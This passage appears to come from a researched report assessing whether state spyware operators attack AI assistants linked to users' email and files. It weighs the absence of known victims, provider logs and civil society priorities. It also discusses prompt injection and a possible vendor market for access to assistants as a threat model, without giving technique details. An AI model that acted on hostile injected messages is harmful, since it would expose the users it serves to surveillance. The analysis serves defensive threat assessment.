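The lack of known cases is almost no evidence about attacks on agents as new as Muse, but it is more informative about assistants that people have been connecting to their email and files since 2025 or earlier. If, for illustration, each victim had a 5% chance of becoming publicly known by now, 20 victims would all have remained unknown about 36% of the time, and 100 victims only 0.6% of the time. If the chance were 1%, 100 victims would all have remained unknown about 37% of the time. These chances are not independent, since finding one victim often leads investigators to others, so having no known cases is somewhat more likely than the calculation suggests. The lack of known cases is therefore reasonable evidence against a large campaign but weak evidence against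 a few careful attacks.

How much we can learn from it also depends on whether attacks on assistants are easier or harder to discover than attacks on phones. They are harder for outside investigators to discover, because the evidence is on the provider's servers, but they may be easier for providers. A provider's records survive when a victim replaces a phone, and the attacker can't delete them the way DarkSword's malware deletes crash logs. The hostile message may also still be in the victim's mailbox.

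If a provider searched its records and reported finding no targeted attacks, that would therefore be much stronger evidence than the lack of reports from Citizen Lab. Google said in 2025 that real attacks were very rare, which is a start, but it did not address whether anyone had singled out particular users.

### What researchers and civil society groups say

Groups that help victims still concentrate on phones. After the Kouloglou case, Citizen Lab urged members of the European Parliament to have their phones checked and turn on Lockdown Mode, and urged technology companies to make their warnings harder to miss. It made no recommendations about AI assistants. SHARE's advice to students and journalists is similar. These groups see the real victims, so their priorities are good evidence of what is happening now, but they would be slower to notice a new kind of attack that leaves no trace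 on the phone.

They also argue that governments face few consequences for using spyware. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that the Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis waited almost five years for a ruling that acknowledged the spying on him. In 2023, the European Parliament asked for a fund to cover victims' legal costs and for free technical help, but neither exists. *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry* (Popa, 2026) reports that civil society groups again demanded accountability, "not impunity", when Kouloglou's case became public. A government that can hack a phone with so little risk has no strong reason to look for a quieter method, though it would also have little to fear if it tried one.

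Google expects more prompt injection, while Proofpoint sees little reason for attackers to change methods as long as deceiving people still works. Proofpoint's caution is persuasive because the company would profit from more alarm.

According to Recorded Future, the spyware industry is moving towards data stored off the phone, including cloud backups. If this continues, vendors may also sell access to assistants. Most of their customers buy finished products, so a government would probably start attacking assistants when a vendor offered a product for it. The first public evidence might be a leaked price list rather than a known victim, since leaked files also described infection through advertisements before investigators confirmed a case.
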